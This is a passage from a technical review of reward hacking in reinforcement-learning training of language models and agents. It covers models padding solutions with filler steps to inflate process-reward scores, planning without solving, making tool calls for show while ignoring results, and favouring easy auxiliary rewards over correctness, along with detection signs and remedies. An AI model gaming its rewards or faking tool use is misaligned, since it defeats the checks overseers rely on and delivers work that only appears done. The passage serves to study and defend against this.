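In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. They rewarded it for correct answers and added the scores of a process reward model to that reward. It ended up less accurate than a model rewarded only for correct answers, and its solutions kept getting longer during training.

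In one problem, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote a few sensible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, then continued with steps that contained only a single word or an emoji. The filler steps shown scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but training added the step scores together, so every positive score raised the total reward, which reached 146.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces positive results with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the sensible steps would score zero, while three filler steps scoring 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13 would total -2.25. "Delta" uses the difference between neighbouring scores, which keeps the total bounded. Both made training more stable for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Under Clip, though, an empty solution also gets the highest possible total from the scorer, which is zero,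 so only the reward for a correct answer encourages the model to write anything.

Cheng and colleagues also attribute the gaming to summing step scores. In their runs, planning steps scored well and the steps that carried out the plan often contained errors, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Its average over five benchmarks fell from 39.5% to about 30% by training step 80. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum kept training stable for over 200 training steps and raised the average to 49.3%.

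Taking the minimum only delayed the problem. At step 270 the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the process reward rose. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A step's score doesn't depend on whether anything follows it, so these openings scored highly. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the scorer alone.

Later work found similar behaviour. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that writes critiques and earns reward when they resemble human ones. When the reward counted how many of the human points the critiques covered, the model wrote far too many. When the reward also penalised irrelevant critiques, the model eventually repeated identical ones, and its outcome reward fell. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat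 early steps to collect partial credit. Its method deducts 0.3 when the scorer detects a loop without a correct answer.

Results from agents that use images also fit the earlier argument for scoring changes in progress instead of levels. *ViStep-RL* (2026) reports a strict success rate of 25.8% on 500 tasks when each step earned the change in progress, compared with 22.6% when each step earned the current level of progress. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.0 to 5.6 points.

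### Tool calls made for show

An agent can also satisfy a rule about using tools while ignoring what the tools return. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. It studied research agents that earned reward for correctly formatted output and correct answers, without step scores. A written criterion such as "makes a valid search" would reward the same behaviour directly.

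After Ma and colleagues gave one agent, DeepResearcher, more tools and retrained it, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. This alone doesn't prove that the searches were for show, since search results include short extracts that may contain the answer. In a more revealing test, they replaced the text returned by a tool with the single word "content", and the agent often carried on as though it had found the information it needed. They print one example and say the pattern was consistent, but don't report how often it occurred.

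Their remedy makes the agent state whether each result was helpful and cite the passages it used. It then tests that statement by changing the evidence. If *q* is the agent's probability of saying "helpful" with the real passages and *q*′ is the probability after a program swaps them for unrelated text, the reward is

$$r=q-q'$$

An agent earns a reward of 0.6 if its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and nothing if it stays at 0.9. When the agent has called a result unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in confidence. The agent also earns rewards for valid citations and for citing evidence that supports its final answer.

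On HotpotQA, a language-model judge accepted 67.2% of this agent's answers, compared with 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions needing several sources, the figures were 78.0% and 67.4%. The rewards may not account for the whole gain, because this agent had also learned from examples written by GPT-5, although training on those examples alone gave only 45.5% and 41.9%. The swap test measures only the agent's use of the word "helpful", so an agent could learn to vary that word correctly and still ignore the evidence when it reasons.

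### When the easier reward wins

Step scores are usually one of several rewards, and how a designer combines the rewards can cause hacking even if each one is reasonable. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on equal rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2, because the model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers.

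*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. Suppose a short guess always earns a point for brevity, while a careful solution is never short but earns a point for correctness 60% of the time. When training adds the two rewards, guessing earns 1 point on average and solving earns 0.6. The paper proves for a simplified one-step problem that training then converges on guessing, even if the model begins by mostly solving.

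They tested this on Qwen3-4B with correctness and one of two auxiliary rewards. One paid for answers under 200 tokens. The other paid for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems had one. The table gives the share of problems solved within four tries:

| How the rewards combine | With brevity reward | Average tokens with brevity reward | With negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
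| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × auxiliary | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% |
| Auxiliary reward only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

The minimum fails here because it gives no reward for a long correct answer, so the model can earn reward only by making a short guess that happens to be right. A small auxiliary weight isn't reliable either. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 were safe for this model with negative answers, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B collapsed to 4.0%, compared with 48.1% for correctness alone.

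Normalisation explains part of this. When no attempt in a group is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the auxiliary weight, as it did with SWE-TRACE's rubric. The weight therefore has no effect on the hardest problems, which the model most needs to learn to solve.

The last row uses a reward that multiplies the auxiliary credit by correctness. If *R*_P is 1 for a correct answer and *R*_A is 1 for the auxiliary behaviour, then

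$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long one earns 0.5, and a wrong one earns 0. These experiments cover single answers in mathematics and programming, so they don't show how well the rule works for agents with many steps.

Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, raising the weight of any reward that is low, unstable or no longer improving. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 55.9% accuracy before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with this method. The rate of correct formatting was 70.2% with adjusted weights, compared with 94.4% with fixed weights. If formatting lagged, the method would shift weight away from accuracy.

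### Reading the warning signs

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, recorded a clear case in an agent that edits film trailers. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn, and another, Gemini 3.1 Pro, helped to judge finished work on the two kinds of editing task that a program couldn't fully check. The table gives averages over 81 test tasks, each attempted four times:

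| Training | Task score | Turns | Tool calls | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 42 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 45 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome reward and fixed step scores | 0.334 | 82 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome reward and fading step scores | 0.447 | 57 | 100 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight on the step scores, the agent learned to inspect its material more often, a sensible habit that the rater rewarded. But after update 30 of 50, the step scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence and often ran out of turns or tokens before delivering anything. The step scores still had some value, since the agent scored 0.239 on the longest kind of task, compared with 0.201 for an agent trained only on outcomes.

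A designer can look for the same pattern in other agents. The figures below are invented, for a coding agent with 200 held-out tasks and 200 newly labelled steps at each check. The last column is the scorer's average score minus the share of steps that people approve:

| Update | Average step score | Held-out success | Steps per attempt | Scorer minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 40% | 20 | +0.02 |
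| 50 | 0.70 | 48% | 21 | +0.03 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 52% | 24 | +0.06 |
| 150 | 0.83 | 51% | 33 | +0.15 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 43% | 52 | +0.31 |

Up to update 100, step scores and success rise together, as they should. By update 150, scores are still rising but success has stalled. The stall isn't proof of hacking, because the agent may have reached the limit of its ability. Even the fall in success from 52% to 43% is inconclusive, because it is only about 1.8 standard errors if the two results are independent.

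The gap between the step scores and human labels gives an earlier warning. It grows by 0.13 between updates 0 and 150, nearly three standard errors, while success is still higher than at the start. Human labels are useful only if the raters can recognise how the agent is gaming its scores. They should see the files and logs as well as the agent's explanation, but not the scorer's output.

Length is harder to interpret. In the film-editing study, the best agent took more turns than the one trained on outcomes alone. In the brevity experiments, hacking cut the average answer to nine tokens. A sudden change in either direction is therefore a reason to read some attempts. The share of attempts that hit a limit is more informative than the average length, because those attempts may end without a result.

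### What designers can do

The most basic protection is an outcome check that is kept out of the reward. Cheng and colleagues recorded whether answers were correct even in runs trained only on the scorer, so they saw the failure at step 270. The check must cover the intended result. For the date bug, that means a protected copy of the failing test and other dates the agent has never seen. The check becomes less independent each time a designer uses it to choose settings or a version of the agent. Open-ended work may have no such check.

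Adding a few verified outcomes to the reward can also help. When Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for a tenth of about 8,000 training problems, training remained stable and average accuracy rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain came from one small benchmark, and the average over the other four rose by only 0.6 points, so stability is a better reason to use this method than accuracy.

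Checking the final answer doesn't prevent padding in solutions that reach a correct result. In another run, the team doubled the process rewards. At step 361 the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Giving such solutions no reward didn't help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed. Penalising the misconduct a monitor catches can make misconduct harder to detect, because training also favours versions that the monitor misses.

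Rewarding steps only when the attempt succeeds applies the rule from the last row of the earlier table to agents. The date agent would get no reward for a persuasive explanation if its repair failed. But this discards the step scores from failed attempts, which matter most when nearly every attempt fails. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) does the opposite, adding process rewards only to failed attempts because successful ones already satisfy every criterion. This helps an agent learn from near misses, but the agent can also get reward by gaming the step scores without succeeding. Rewarding steps only in successful attempts is safer once successes are common, provided the outcome check is sound.

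Retraining the scorer on newly labeled steps from the current agent can give it more examples of tricks that were rare in the original data. In the earlier example, 1,000 random steps from the original agent would contain about one useless edit. Once such edits make up 13% of steps, a new sample of 1,000 would contain about 130. Cheng and colleagues call repeated retraining essential but leave it to future work. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a method that alternates between updating the scorer and the policy. Neither source measures the benefit of retraining separately, and new labels won't help if the raters believe the false explanations.

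Smaller steps can make it easier for a rater to connect a claim with the action it describes, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. They also give an agent more opportunities for padding and can let it spread a trick over several steps instead of one. The harness, rather than the agent, should decide where steps end. In one version of Cheng and colleagues' method, the calculation penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into one step.

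Capping the total reward from step scores limits how much reward an agent can gain by padding, but normalisation can cancel the effect of a low weight, as it did in the multi-reward experiments. Lowering the weight to zero partway through training is more dependable. Zhao and colleagues did this between updates 20 and 30 and got the best overall result in their table. They chose that interval after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, so another project would need its own trial run or a live outcome measure to set the schedule.

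Early stopping keeps the version of the agent from before its held-out success fell. Cheng and colleagues already rely on it in their benchmark averages, which use the best version saved during each run. They saved a version every 50 steps, while the collapse after step 361 took about five steps. A project with similar settings could lose up to 49 steps of good training by returning to the last saved version, and more if it needs several checks to confirm the fall in success.
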